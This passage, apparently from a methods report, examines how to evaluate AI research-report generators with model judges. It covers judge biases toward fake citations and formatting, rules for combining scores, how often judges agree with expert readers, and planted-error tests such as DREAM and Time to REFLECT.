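### What the remedies achieve

A warning can help a judge resist fake citations. When Yin and colleagues described the bias in the prompt, accuracy on answers with fake citations rose from 78.8% to 90.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 51.0% to 74.8% for Gemma. Asking the judge to review its first verdict for the same bias helped less, raising Claude's accuracy to 84.4%. In the review, the judge usually identified the citation as fake but still called its verdict unbiased. A review that didn't name the bias raised Claude's accuracy by only two points.

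The evaluator therefore needs to know which biases to warn about, and there may be many. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used one model to search for biases in seven smaller ones and found between 14 and 48 in each, including a preference for unusual information. It counted any feature that raised the error rate at all, so some of these may be due to chance.

Training can also reduce bias. Zhou and colleagues trained a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of misleading answers, and the share of its correct verdicts that flipped fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without those examples reduced the share to 20.7%.

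In these tests, the fake citations always appear in the worse answer, so a judge that distrusted every cited answer would get a perfect score. Zhou and colleagues' trained judge may have overcorrected in this way, since it was more accurate on the altered answers (77.4%) than on the originals (72.1%). A research report ought to have citations, so an evaluator who adds a warning should also test the judge on pairs in which the better report has more of them. It is safer still to have the judge of writing and analysis ignore citations and to check them separately against their sources.

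Soumik found that having judges reason step by step before giving a verdict reduced the formatting bias score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. A fuller procedure that combined reasoning, criteria and both reading orders raised Claude's agreement with human preferences from 58.0% to 69.5%, but slightly increased its formatting bias, to 0.73. A judge can evidently agree with people more often and still favour formatted text. Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before judging, which takes little work.

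Reading each pair in both orders can lower a judge's accuracy if differing verdicts count as a tie, because some correct verdicts are lost. On pairs with one clearly better answer, this rule lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%. *LiveResearchBench* averages the scores from the two readings, which keeps more information.

The prompt can also shift marks. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) cites evidence that the order of the criteria and the labels on the scores affect the marks judges give. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that locking the rubric makes judges more consistent. All the reports in a comparison should therefore go through exactly the same prompt.

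### Three ways to combine the same marks

Suppose a judge without these biases has marked two reports out of 10. Report A is pleasant to read but poorly supported, while Report B is plainer and well supported.

| Quality | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | 9 | 6 |
| Coverage | 8 | 7 |
| Instruction following | 9 | 8 |
| Analysis | 7 | 7 |
| Citation support | 4 | 9 |

The winner depends on what the evaluator does with the last row.

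| Rule | Report A | Report B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the first four marks | 8.25 | 7.0 | A |
| Average all five marks | 7.4 | 7.4 | Tie |
| Multiply the four-mark average by support as a fraction | 8.25 × 0.4 = 3.3 | 7.0 × 0.9 = 6.3 | B |

The first rule covers the same qualities as RACE, which has no mark for support. The second gives support a weight of one fifth, the weight at which these two reports tie. A lower weight would make A the winner and a higher one B, so an evaluator who sets the weights after seeing the marks can choose which report wins.

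An average lets strengths make up for weaknesses, even serious ones. *LiveResearchBench* gives four of its marks equal weight in an average. In its 2025 results, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research scored 85.0 for coverage but only 30.9 for citing its claims. Its average of 62.9 still put it ahead of Claude 4.1 Opus, which had more even marks and averaged 61.8.

Multiplying prevents this, on the reasoning that good coverage and analysis are worth little if readers can't confirm the claims. But the rule is harsh, because an unsupported claim may still be true, as 9 of the 16 in the example report are. It also magnifies errors in measuring support. Changing only the counting rule moved the example report's citation precision between 60% and 88%. If the report's other four marks averaged 8, multiplying that average by precision would give a score between 4.8 and 7.0, while averaging all five marks would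 give 7.6 to 8.2. An evaluator who multiplies should use citation recall, which is harder to inflate than precision.

### Minimum standards

A third option is to require a minimum mark for support and rank only the reports that reach it. With a minimum of 6, Report A is excluded, whatever its other marks. This suits faults that good analysis cannot excuse, such as a fabricated reference or dangerous medical advice.

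*ResearchRubrics* shows why a total needs this protection. It labels some criteria mandatory but adds all the points together, so a report can miss a mandatory criterion worth five points and make up the loss by meeting two optional ones worth three and two. As the paper notes, a score of 60% might mean dangerous gaps in the essentials or only a lack of polish. Requiring every mandatory criterion, or at least reporting those criteria separately, would distinguish the two cases.

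The drawback of a strict minimum is that two practically equal reports, with support marks of 5.9 and 6.1, can get opposite results. The way citations are counted can also change the result. If the minimum for citation precision were 70%, the example report would pass on the expert's count (75%) but fail if the software counted paywalled articles as failures (63%). A person should therefore review reports near the minimum, and the evaluator should set the minimum before seeing any results.

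### What readability is worth

Readability is worth including in the score because clear writing makes errors easier to find. A reader can see exactly what each sentence claims and which source it relies on. In Soumik's study, people slightly preferred formatted answers, which may reflect a real benefit as well as taste.

Readability and sound content don't always go together. In *LiveResearchBench*, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 81.9 for presentation but 50.8 for citing its claims, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest presentation mark (51.9) and the highest for consistency (76.5). The presentation mark doesn't measure only readability, though, since six of its ten questions are about references and citation style.

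It is fairest to publish readability separately, next to the content score, with a low minimum so that an unreadable report can't win. On the four marks other than readability, Report A averages 7.0 and Report B averages 7.75, which breaks the tie in B's favour. Readers can still see that Report A is better written (9 against 6) and decide how much that matters. For a ministry with an editor, B is the better starting point, because improving its prose takes less work than finding evidence for A's unsupported claims.

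## Comparing the scores with expert readers

The usual way to test a scoring method is to ask experts which reports they prefer and see whether the scores put the reports in the same order. Six of the 12 benchmarks that Hwang and colleagues compare rely on such preferences. The percentage of agreement depends heavily on how the test was set up, and experts may prefer a report for reasons that have little to do with its evidence.

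### Agreement about agents and about single reports

Suppose agents X, Y and Z each answer three questions, and an expert and an evaluator both mark the nine reports out of 10. The marks are invented.

| Question | Expert's marks (X, Y, Z) | Evaluator's marks (X, Y, Z) | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone bans | 9, 7, 5 | 7, 8, 5 | 2 of 3 |
| Homework | 6, 7, 4 | 8, 6, 5 | 2 of 3 |
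| Class sizes | 9, 4, 6 | 9, 7, 5 | 2 of 3 |
| Average | 8, 6, 5 | 8, 7, 5 | 3 of 3 |

The expert and the evaluator put six of the nine pairs in the same order, an agreement rate of 67%. Kendall's tau, the rank correlation used earlier for TREC, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, which gives 0.33 for each question.

But tau is 1 for the averages, because both rank X first, Y second and Z third. The evaluator's mistakes about single reports cancel out. This evaluator could help a ministry choose an agent, but the ministry shouldn't rely on it to choose between two reports on phone bans.

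### How often experts and scores agree

Hwang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge when they tested ScholarQA-CS2, which scores literature reviews on coverage, relevance and citations. They hired five experts, four with a PhD and one with a master's degree, and collected their judgments in three settings.

| Setting | Questions | What the experts did | Pairs of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
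| Overall preference | 200, assigned at random | Ranked three reports per question, with ties allowed | 600 |
| Near-expert | 20, which the experts picked to suit their fields | Marked relevance, coverage and citations, then ranked the reports | 60 |
| Deep-expert | 25, which the experts wrote about topics they knew intimately | The same as the near-experts | 75 |

Ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes, or 90 minutes with the detailed marking.

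In the overall-preference setting, two experts judged every pair and agreed with each other 55.0% of the time. The benchmark's total score agreed with the experts 51.6% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other. Guessing would usually be right less than half the time, because a tie counts as a third possible verdict. On pairs where the two experts agreed, the score matched them 62.4% of the time.

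The rank correlation (tau) between the score and the experts' judgments was 0.40 for systems and 0.25 for single reports. The 0.40 is rough because, with only six systems, swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes tau by 0.13. It rises to 0.70 without Elicit, a literature-review tool that the score ranked second and the experts ranked fifth. The researchers had put all the reports into one format to keep style from influencing the experts, and they suspect this made Elicit's reports look worse than intended.

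Changing the judge made little difference to agreement with the experts, which ranged from 51.5% to 57.1% across six judge set-ups, including ones with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the disagreement comes from the experts' different ideas of a good report. One expert's rankings followed their own marks for relevance and coverage, while another gave far more weight to whether citations supported the claims.

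### Near-experts and deep experts

The total score matched near-experts' rankings on 65.0% of pairs and deep experts' rankings on 57.3%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that a model judge can estimate how a general researcher would assess a report, but not how a specialist would.

The samples are too small to settle this. The percentages represent 39 of 60 pairs and 43 of 75, so chance alone could produce the gap. The deep-expert setting also used different questions, an extra expert and another system in place of Elicit.

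In a follow-up, experts reviewed 151 cases in which they and the judge had disagreed about whether a passage was relevant, with the judge's reasons where available. Near-experts and deep experts both kept their own verdicts about 15% to 17% of the time, but near-experts switched to the judge's verdict more often, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective. A judge's explanation therefore seems more likely to persuade someone who doesn't know the exact topic.

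### Why agreement rates from different studies don't compare

Counting ties differently can change an agreement rate by more than 20 points. In the 55.0% figure, a pair counts as a disagreement if one expert declares a tie and the other picks a winner. Hwang and colleagues report that giving half credit in these cases raises agreement to 82.9%, but half credit could add at most 22.5 points. Full credit could produce the reported increase. If they gave full credit, the experts picked opposite winners in only about 17% of pairs, and most disagreements were about whether there was a winner.

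The choice of systems matters even more. The next table uses the same experts and the same scoring method throughout.

| Systems compared | Experts agree with each other | Scores agree with experts |
|---|---|---|
| The two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| The three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Three of clearly different quality | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| The best and the worst | 73.1% | 83.7% |

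A benchmark's developers could therefore report 43% or 84% without changing the benchmark. The lower figures matter more to someone choosing between leading agents.

*DeepResearch Bench* reports that its quality score, RACE, agreed with experts on 71.3% of pairs, while the experts agreed with each other on 68.4%. These figures can't be compared directly with the 51.6% and 55.0% for ScholarQA-CS2. Du and colleagues used 50 tasks in Chinese and four agents, two of which were clearly stronger by RACE's own scores. Their experts also gave each report a numerical score, which makes exact ties less likely than ranking with medals does.

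It is also unclear how Du and colleagues calculated the 71.3%. They say they compared RACE with the average of three experts' scores on 300 pairs. But they report 58.89% agreement for a judge with a plain prompt, which 300 pairs can't produce, because 176 matches would give 58.67% and 177 would give 59.00%. All their agreement rates fit 900 comparisons, so they may have compared the judge with each expert separately or run the judge three times.

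RACE's 71.3% agreement with the experts also does not show that it evaluates reports better than they do. A judge that always sided with the majority of three experts would agree with each of them more often than the experts agreed with one another, even if the majority had missed a false claim.

Du and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.995 between the agents' average RACE scores and their average expert scores. This measures how closely the two sets of averages follow a straight line, and a high value is easy to get with only four agents. The judge with a plain prompt reached 0.989 even though it agreed with the experts on fewer than 59% of pairs. Within single tasks, RACE's average rank correlation with the experts was only 0.59, even after the researchers removed 13 tasks on which the experts were inconsistent.

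### Judges on longer texts

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (June 2026) introduces LongJudgeBench, which compares model judges with human verdicts on research reports, scientific surveys and other long texts. Across eight judges and four kinds of prompt, average agreement was 56.4%. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference text, reached 67.4%.

LongJudgeBench includes the Chinese reports from *DeepResearch Bench*. Giving the judges a rubric raised their average agreement with the experts on these reports from 54.8% to 70.8%. With the rubric, all eight judges, from the small, old GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.2, scored between 69.0% and 72.0%. The experts agreed with each other only 68.4% of the time, so their verdicts may be too inconsistent to show which judge is better.

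The judges did worse on 640 other research reports in Chinese and English, averaging 47.9% with a rubric. A score below 50% doesn't necessarily mean they did worse than guessing, because wrongly called ties and runs that produced no verdict count as errors. The human annotators marked these reports for logical structure, presentation and bias but did not check the facts exhaustively, so a judge could match them perfectly and still miss an invented statistic.

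In one case, though, people recognized the weakness of a report that the judge scored highly. A user had asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The report, about 12,000 tokens long, explained the software at length but gave only a few sentences to the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87.

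### When preference rewards polish

Agreement with experts doesn't show that an evaluation measures substance unless the experts' preferences depend on substance. If readers and a model judge both prefer long, confident reports with many citations, they will agree whether or not the citations support the reports' claims. Model judges are known to favor these features, as the previous section described, and there is evidence that people favor some of them too.

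In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from ordinary users who compared two answers from AI systems that could search the web. In their statistical model of the votes, longer answers tended to win (coefficient 0.334), as did answers with more citations (0.209).

A language model then checked whether the cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so users rewarded the two almost equally. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. These are correlations, and answers with irrelevant citations may have had other qualities that users liked. The users were also judging chat answers, which are much shorter than research reports.

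Similarly, for literature reviews, *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that evaluators consistently gave higher preference scores to responses with more citations, even over more selective responses with other merits. It calls this a visual bias that favours apparent comprehensiveness over depth.

Newer evidence suggests that the instructions people receive may affect which report they prefer. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the team's systems, one running the open model GLM-5 and the other GPT-5.6 Sol. On 17 topics, TREC's assessors compared reports as a whole and preferred the GLM-5 system on 13, although it covered fewer of the essential points (85% against 89%). On 25 other topics, the assessors listed the required facts from documents before comparing the reports. They then leaned towards the GPT-5.6 Sol system, which again had the higher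 coverage, but the difference could be due to chance.

Readability is one possible explanation for the first result. The GLM-5 reports averaged 22 words per sentence, against 35 for the other system, and were easier to read on all 17 topics. But the topics with the largest gaps in readability were not the ones with the strongest preferences, so Zendel and colleagues treat this explanation as plausible but unproven. The change of topics may also explain why the preference reversed.

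An expert who compares the two reports in the previous section without opening their sources may prefer the readable Report A to the well-supported Report B. If a validation study treats that preference as the correct answer, it will count a score as wrong for ranking B higher on the strength of its citations, while a score that doesn't measure citation support will match the expert.

### Whether experts notice bad citations

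The main reply is that experts, unlike casual users, care whether citations are sound. In Hwang and colleagues' near-expert and deep-expert settings, the benchmark's citation precision score matched the experts' rankings on about half the pairs, while its coverage score matched them on only a quarter. They take this as a sign that experts consider whether citations are valid even when giving an overall preference.

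However, these experts had just spent much of their time checking citations, which may have made them more conscious of citations. In the overall-preference setting, where nobody had asked them to check citations, the two citation scores agreed with their rankings on about 42% of pairs and the coverage score on 47%. On pairs where both experts gave the same verdict, the citation scores agreed more often than the coverage score, at about 59% against 54%.

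*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons that 102 researchers made between scientific answers, and another 169 made by 31 PhD-level annotators. Other things being equal, both groups tended to prefer answers with fewer citations in total but a wider spread of sources.

The smaller group also penalised answers whose numbered citations didn't match the reference list. An increase of one standard deviation in mismatches went with a 10.1-point fall in the chance of winning, while the four model judges showed no comparable penalty. But a reader can spot a mismatched number without opening a source, so the penalty doesn't show that the annotators checked whether the sources supported the claims. Length also had a larger effect in that group, at 21.4 points. Hou and colleagues warn that even experts sometimes judge citations by shortcuts.

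### Asking experts narrower questions

A more direct test is to have people and the judge mark the same claims. Hwang and colleagues first let the experts choose which claims to check, so the experts and the judge often marked different ones. In a follow-up, 15 AI researchers marked 80 claims that the judge had also marked. They agreed with the judge 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support (citation recall) and 75% of the time on whether a citation supported its claim (citation precision).

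These rates are more informative about citation checking than a general preference is, but they don't show the direction of the errors. In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher had rejected. On these claims, its citation recall would therefore be about 22 points higher than the researchers'. A validation study should report how often the judge is too lenient and how often it is too strict, as well as the overall rate.

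Hwang and colleagues recommend using overall preferences only to validate rankings of systems. To validate a particular measure, such as coverage or citation recall, human annotators should follow instructions that closely match the judge's. Published agreement rates should come with details of the annotators' expertise, the systems compared and the disagreements. Apart from the follow-up on citations, the study's results come from only five annotators.

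They also recommend choosing annotators to suit the purpose. An education researcher who has studied phone bans is the right person to judge whether a report on them misses an important study, but someone with broader knowledge may better predict what general readers will think. For citations, Hou and colleagues suggest giving annotators clear criteria and tools that show the relevant passages in each source. An evaluator who records the citation judgments separately from overall preferences can then find reports that experts liked even though their sources supported them weakly.

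## Planting errors to see whether the evaluator notices

In a planted-error test, the tester inserts a known flaw into a report and checks whether the evaluator's score falls. This method does not rely on what experts prefer or notice.

### How to run the test

1. **Choose a passage.** Pick one that a person has already checked. Other parts of the report may have faults, because both versions will share them.
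2. **Insert one flaw.** Change a date, swap two citations or remove the evidence for a conclusion. Keep the length and style the same, or the judge may mark the new version down for being shorter or clumsier.
3. **Confirm the flaw.** Have a person check that the edited passage contains it and the original doesn't.
4. **Score both versions.** Use the same prompt and give no hint of which version is which.
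5. **Count the results.** Record how often the sound version wins, ties and loses.

Checking the planted flaw is most important when a language model writes the flawed text. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a test set in which a wrong setting cut some deliberately false answers to a few words without warning. A judge could have rejected those answers just for being short. Small edits to an existing text are safer because software can compare the two versions. When Ballı put a similar fault into a test set made by such edits, a simple text comparison caught every case.

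*Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) found that the same change affected judges' scores differently depending on where it appeared in a document, even in documents of five sentences or fewer. A tester should therefore vary where the errors are planted. A tester can also plant more and more errors and check whether the score keeps falling, as *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) does with factual errors.

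Scores can vary even when the same report is marked twice. When Wang and colleagues marked 30 unchanged financial reports a second time, one judge's average moved by 2.5 points. They then deleted every passage that answered one question on the checklist. Its average score fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with another. Scores for unrelated questions moved about as little as they had when the unchanged reports were marked again, so the missing content explains the fall.

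Harmless edits are a useful comparison for planted errors. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a toolkit for testing judges, includes edits that should change a verdict and edits that shouldn't, such as a new layout or a paraphrase. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, used this design on 133 AI papers. They had a model damage each paper's logic, for example by lowering a result until it no longer supported the conclusion. They also made harmless versions with changes such as British spelling.

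Dycke and Gurevych tested 12 automatic reviewing systems, and none reacted significantly more to damaged logic than to harmless edits. To check that the test could detect a reaction, they added an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the flaw and lowered its score, and the test easily detected the difference. The 12 systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

### DREAM, an evaluator that does its own research

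In February 2026, Ben Avraham and colleagues published DREAM, an evaluator that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and can search the web like the agents it judges. They call this principle capability parity.

An agent first researches the question without seeing any report, then writes a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the facts that an up-to-date answer needs. It also writes harder questions about the reasoning, each with a plan for finding the report's argument and testing it against outside sources. A model then marks the report against the checklist, and an agent with search tools carries out the plans. The reasoning score starts at 10, and the agent deducts points for logical gaps, unsupported inferences and ignored counter-evidence.

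A separate process checks whether the report's 30 most important claims are true. It words its searches neutrally, so for a claim that inflation has dropped to 2%, it might search for "current inflation rate". It then looks for evidence for and against each claim. Claims that it can't settle don't count towards the score.

Searching improved the checklists. Human annotators rated the items for relevance, clarity and verifiability. Items that a model wrote from memory averaged 0.79 out of 1, and items from the agent with search averaged 0.92. Verifiability improved most, from 0.73 to 0.91.

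### Outdated reports

For DREAM's first test, Ben Avraham and colleagues chose 20 questions whose answers had changed recently, such as the legal status of TikTok in the United States. An agent wrote three reports on each question. The first used information up to December 2025, the second used only pages published before January 2025, and the third used only pages published before January 2024. The table compares DREAM's coverage score with two scores from RACE, which grades a report against a reference report.

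| Latest information in the report | DREAM coverage | RACE comprehensiveness | RACE insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 79.35 | 50.02 | 50.54 |
| January 2025 | 44.80 | 50.04 | 48.78 |
| January 2024 | 22.34 | 44.81 | 41.68 |

The TikTok criteria show why the scores behaved so differently. RACE's criteria required the report to give the deadline for selling TikTok's US business, while DREAM's checklist required the specific date, January 23, 2026. A report with last year's deadline could therefore meet the RACE criterion but not DREAM's.

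Win counts show the difference between the metrics more clearly than the averages do. The current report beat the January 2025 version on 18 of the 20 questions under DREAM, but on only 10 under RACE comprehensiveness, as expected by chance. On the question about the current pope, the January 2025 report scored higher than the current one under RACE (53.80 against 48.29) but received zero under DREAM, because a new pope took office in May 2025 and the report was out of date.

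One unusual result helped keep RACE's average flat. For a question about the US Bitcoin reserve, the January 2025 report scored 79.21 for comprehensiveness and the current one 48.34. Without that question, the average would have fallen from 50.1 to 48.5. RACE did better with the oldest reports, ranking the current version higher on 16 of the 20 questions.

The agent wrote each report from scratch, so the versions may differ in more than their dates, and this isn't a pure planted-error test. Those other differences may be why DREAM twice ranked the January 2025 report higher. The choice of questions also suited DREAM, since a checklist of recent facts is most useful where the facts have changed. Its advantage would probably be smaller on a stable topic.

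### Flawed reasoning

Ben Avraham and colleagues next had the agent write two reports from the same sources on each of 10 questions, such as how a price cut would affect sales. One report had sound reasoning, while the other read just as smoothly but contained planted flaws, including circular arguments and cherry-picked evidence. DREAM's reasoning score was about 40% lower for the flawed reports. The RACE score was about 9% lower, and several flawed reports scored higher than their sound counterparts.

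The two percentages exaggerate the difference between the methods, because RACE's formula compresses gaps between reports. If a sound report scored 50 and the flawed one scored 9% less, the flawed report's underlying marks would be about 17% lower. DREAM's agent also has instructions to deduct points for faults much like the planted ones. Still, a method that sometimes scores the flawed report higher is a poor guide to reasoning, whatever its scale.

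### False claims with matching citations

The last of the three tests used single claims instead of whole reports. Ben Avraham and colleagues wrote 15 pairs of claims, one true and one false in each pair, and gave every claim a citation to a real web page supporting it. One false claim was that drivers must change their engine oil every 3,000 miles, and its citation led to a page that gives the same advice. The researchers then replaced more and more of the true claims with false ones and scored each set of 15.

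FACT compares a claim only with the page it cites, and its score stayed at about 100% even when every claim was false. Its judge correctly found that the cited pages supported the claims. A better model or a stricter prompt wouldn't have helped, because the evidence that the claims were false was on pages FACT never opens. DREAM looks for other sources, and its factual score fell almost in proportion to the share of false claims.

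Some of the false claims, such as that the Earth is flat, were so easy that a model could reject them from memory. Others were less clear-cut. For example, the researchers treated the claim that 46% of bitcoin transactions involve illegal activity as false because less than 1% of cryptocurrency volume is illicit, but share of transactions and share of volume are different measures. The test is therefore stronger evidence of what FACT can't do than of how well DREAM would handle an obscure figure in a market report.

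All three tests were small, and the researchers were testing their own method. When they later used DREAM to compare three open-source agents, changing the model that ran the evaluation changed the agents' ranking only on writing quality. Their scores changed more. Tongyi Deep Research scored 40.6 for reasoning when Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran the evaluation and 56.2 when DeepSeek-V3.2 did, so DREAM scores aren't comparable when different models run the evaluation. Searching also makes DREAM slower and more expensive than an ordinary judge.

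### REFLECT and the errors that leave the score unchanged

A larger test appeared in May 2026. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, built a benchmark of 472 pairs, each with an original and a version containing one planted flaw. In 272 pairs, the flaw is in the record of an agent's work, such as a badly chosen search. The other 200 pairs are reports, with between 26 and 30 examples of each of seven flaws:

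- **Missing coverage:** the text skips or barely explains part of the answer.
- **Drift:** the text moves away from the question.
- **Bad citation:** the cited source doesn't support the claim.
- **Missing evidence:** a conclusion has lost its support.
- **Invention:** a stated fact is false.
- **Poor writing:** the text has errors or is hard to read.
- **Incoherence:** the text contradicts itself or lacks order.

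A language model wrote the flaws, changing one passage and leaving the rest alone. Two people then checked every pair and agreed closely (kappa of 0.86).

Fourteen models scored each version separately on several criteria. The table shows how often six of them scored the original report higher. Missing coverage and drift form one category in the table, and the three evidence faults form another.

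| Judge | Coverage and drift | Citations, evidence and facts | Writing | Coherence | All 200 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-codex | 39.7% | 51.8% | 43.3% | 55.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.1% | 43.4% | 43.3% | 65.5% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 34.5% | 44.6% | 43.3% | 58.6% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.7% | 33.7% | 36.7% | 48.3% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 37.3% | 26.7% | 48.3% | 35.0% |
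| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.4% | 30.1% | 23.3% | 31.0% | 32.5% |

Ties count as failures here, so the best result, 47.5%, isn't directly comparable to the 50% expected from a coin flip. The lowest results must consist mostly of ties. Qwen3-32B, for example, preferred the original in none of the 140 pairs with flawed reasoning steps. A judge that picked winners at random would have been right about 70 times, so Qwen3-32B must have missed the errors and given nearly every pair equal scores.

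The ties that *DeepResearch RewardBench* found among real reports arose because judges often gave the same few scores, most commonly 80 and 85 out of 100. Having judges compare two reports directly raised accuracy by an average of 24.8 points. In *Time to REFLECT*, judges also did better when they averaged several scores than when they gave one overall score, as one would expect if ties were the main problem.

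Results in the middle of the range are harder to interpret because the published figures count only wins. A judge with 38% wins, 38% losses and 24% ties would be doing no better than chance, while one with 38% wins and no losses would have noticed more than a third of the flaws. Random variation might explain why GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-5.4, since a judge whose marks vary more will have fewer ties and so more wins by chance. Anyone who repeats the test should publish the losses too and use newer judges.

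### Marking passages or whole reports

One bad sentence has little effect on the mark for a 3,000-word report, so Wang, He and colleagues also had four of the judges mark single passages. The table gives the share of report pairs in which the original got the higher mark.

| Judge | Whole report, several criteria | Passage, several criteria | Whole report, one mark | Passage, one mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
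| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.5% | 56.9% | 12.5% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.0% | 55.3% | 32.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5% | 45.5% | 14.5% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5% | 34.0% | 10.5% | 25.4% |

Every judge did better when it marked passages instead of whole reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 won more than 50% of the time, so their wins outnumbered their losses even if there were no ties. To pass 50%, they also had to mark on several criteria. When GPT-5.4 gave only one overall mark, reading passages instead of whole reports improved its score by less than three points. Asking the judges to reason step by step mainly helped the stronger ones.

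The gain may be smaller in practice. A judge given only the edited passage doesn't have to locate it, whereas a judge marking an ordinary report must check every passage, and some marks will vary by chance.

Reading the whole report worked better for catching drift, because a paragraph about classroom software can seem sensible until the reader remembers that the question was about government policy. Judging one passage at a time worked better for catching missing evidence, poor writing and, surprisingly, missing coverage. The design of the flaws may explain the coverage result. In the published example, the edit shortened an explanation of an investment model, so the gap was visible within the passage. If a report on phone bans left out primary schools, no single passage would show it. An evaluator who has marked every passage still needs to check the whole report for coverage and drift.

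### Picking the best of several reports, and the cost

Some developers have an agent produce several answers and keep the one with the highest score. To imitate this, Wang, He and colleagues gave judges an original and four to seven flawed versions. A judge succeeded only if it scored the original above all the flawed versions. Judges succeeded less often than when they had only one flawed version to compare with the original. The drop was large for records of agents' work and smaller for reports.

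Results for real reports are mixed. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, GPT-4.1 picked the better of two reports 92% of the time, the best of three 60% of the time and the best of four 58% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 82%, 91% and 81%. The sets used different questions, and there were only 33 sets of four, so these figures don't establish a trend. But we can't assume that a judge's accuracy on pairs will hold for larger sets.

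Wang, He and colleagues also estimated what each set-up with a commercial model would cost. The more expensive ones usually detected more flaws, and the best results came from comparing two versions directly with step-by-step reasoning. Judging the records of agents' work gave less value for money because the records are long and the judges still missed many flaws. An evaluator on a small budget could compare marking methods with a cheap model before paying for a stronger one.

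### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

The planted flaws in *Time to REFLECT* are of kinds that occur naturally, but many are much smaller than the natural examples in the same paper. One real report, on Canada's policy on autonomous weapons, began well and then broke down into long strings of repeated words. Another covered Germany and Japan in detail when the user had asked about Europe, Asia and the Americas. By comparison, one planted flaw changed "selenate" to "selenite", a different compound, and another changed "admits" to "admit", an error that does the reader little harm if the judge misses it.

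Natural errors can also be harder to spot than planted ones. Hirsch and colleagues describe an agent that put PwC's planned spending on AI at roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income. The agent took the figure from documents it had read but cited a source that didn't contain it. Nothing in the sentence looks wrong, so an evaluator would have to open the cited source to notice the error.

Errors written by a model may be tidier than real ones. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's mistakes with real students' mistakes. Annotators rated the model's as more plausible (4.27 against 3.78 out of 5) because each tended to show one clear misunderstanding, while the students' were messier. That study is about programming, but Wang, He and colleagues also used a model to write their flaws and kept each one small and separate. The real report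 on Canada, however, had three of their seven flaws at once.

The mix of planted errors also differs from the mix of real ones. Drift and invention each make up about 15% of the planted report flaws, but Hwang and colleagues found that real systems strayed off topic more often than they made things up. A judge's average detection rate on planted flaws therefore can't be used to estimate how many real errors it would catch.

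Dycke and Gurevych conclude that a reviewer that doesn't react to planted flaws will also fail on real papers, and that one that does react may still do badly on them. The second claim is sound, but the first is too strong when the planted flaws are tiny, since a judge could miss one changed letter and still notice that half a report is nonsense.

An alternative is to use reports that went wrong naturally on questions with known answers. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) does this with reports from AI agents working in simulated laboratories. On 19 of the 21 tasks that had both correct and wrong reports, every correct report outscored every wrong one. However, the researchers had selected runs that passed and runs that failed, which made a clean separation more likely. Most research questions also have no known answer to check against. *Litmus* (2026), a system for designing evaluation measures, treats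 the two approaches as complementary, with damaged outputs showing whether a score reacts to the damage and real outputs showing whether it tracks quality.

### A small test on the example report

An assessor can run a useful test with a few edits. The example report on phone bans has many faults, but the expert has recorded them all, so the assessor can choose sound passages to edit. Suppose the report also includes the sound reconciliation of the three exam-score studies. The table lists five flaws and two harmless changes.

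| Change | Score to watch | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a real reference that supports one claim with an invented one | References that exist | Falls from 19 to 18 of 20 |
| Swap the citations of two supported claims on different subjects | Citation precision | Falls from 24 to 22 of 32 |
| Make a true, supported claim false and cite a real page with the same mistake | Factual correctness | Falls from 30 to 29 of 40 |
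| Replace the passage on one essential point with repetition of equal length | Coverage of essential points | Falls from 7 to 6 of 10 |
| Replace the reconciliation with the false one | Synthesis | Falls |
| Reword a paragraph without changing its meaning | All | No change |
| Change the headings and layout | All except presentation | No change |

Making the same changes to three other reports that experts have checked gives 20 flawed versions. The assessor should put the flaws in different places, and score each original twice to see how much its scores vary when the text stays the same.

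The total score may be too coarse to show whether the evaluator noticed a planted error. One false claim in 40 lowers factual correctness by only 2.5 points, the same amount the average changed when Wang and colleagues re-marked unchanged reports. The verdict on the edited claim is a better measure. For flaws in reasoning, the assessor can ask the judge to list the report's weaknesses and check whether the planted one appears, as *ProReviewer* (2026) does with reviews of scientific papers.

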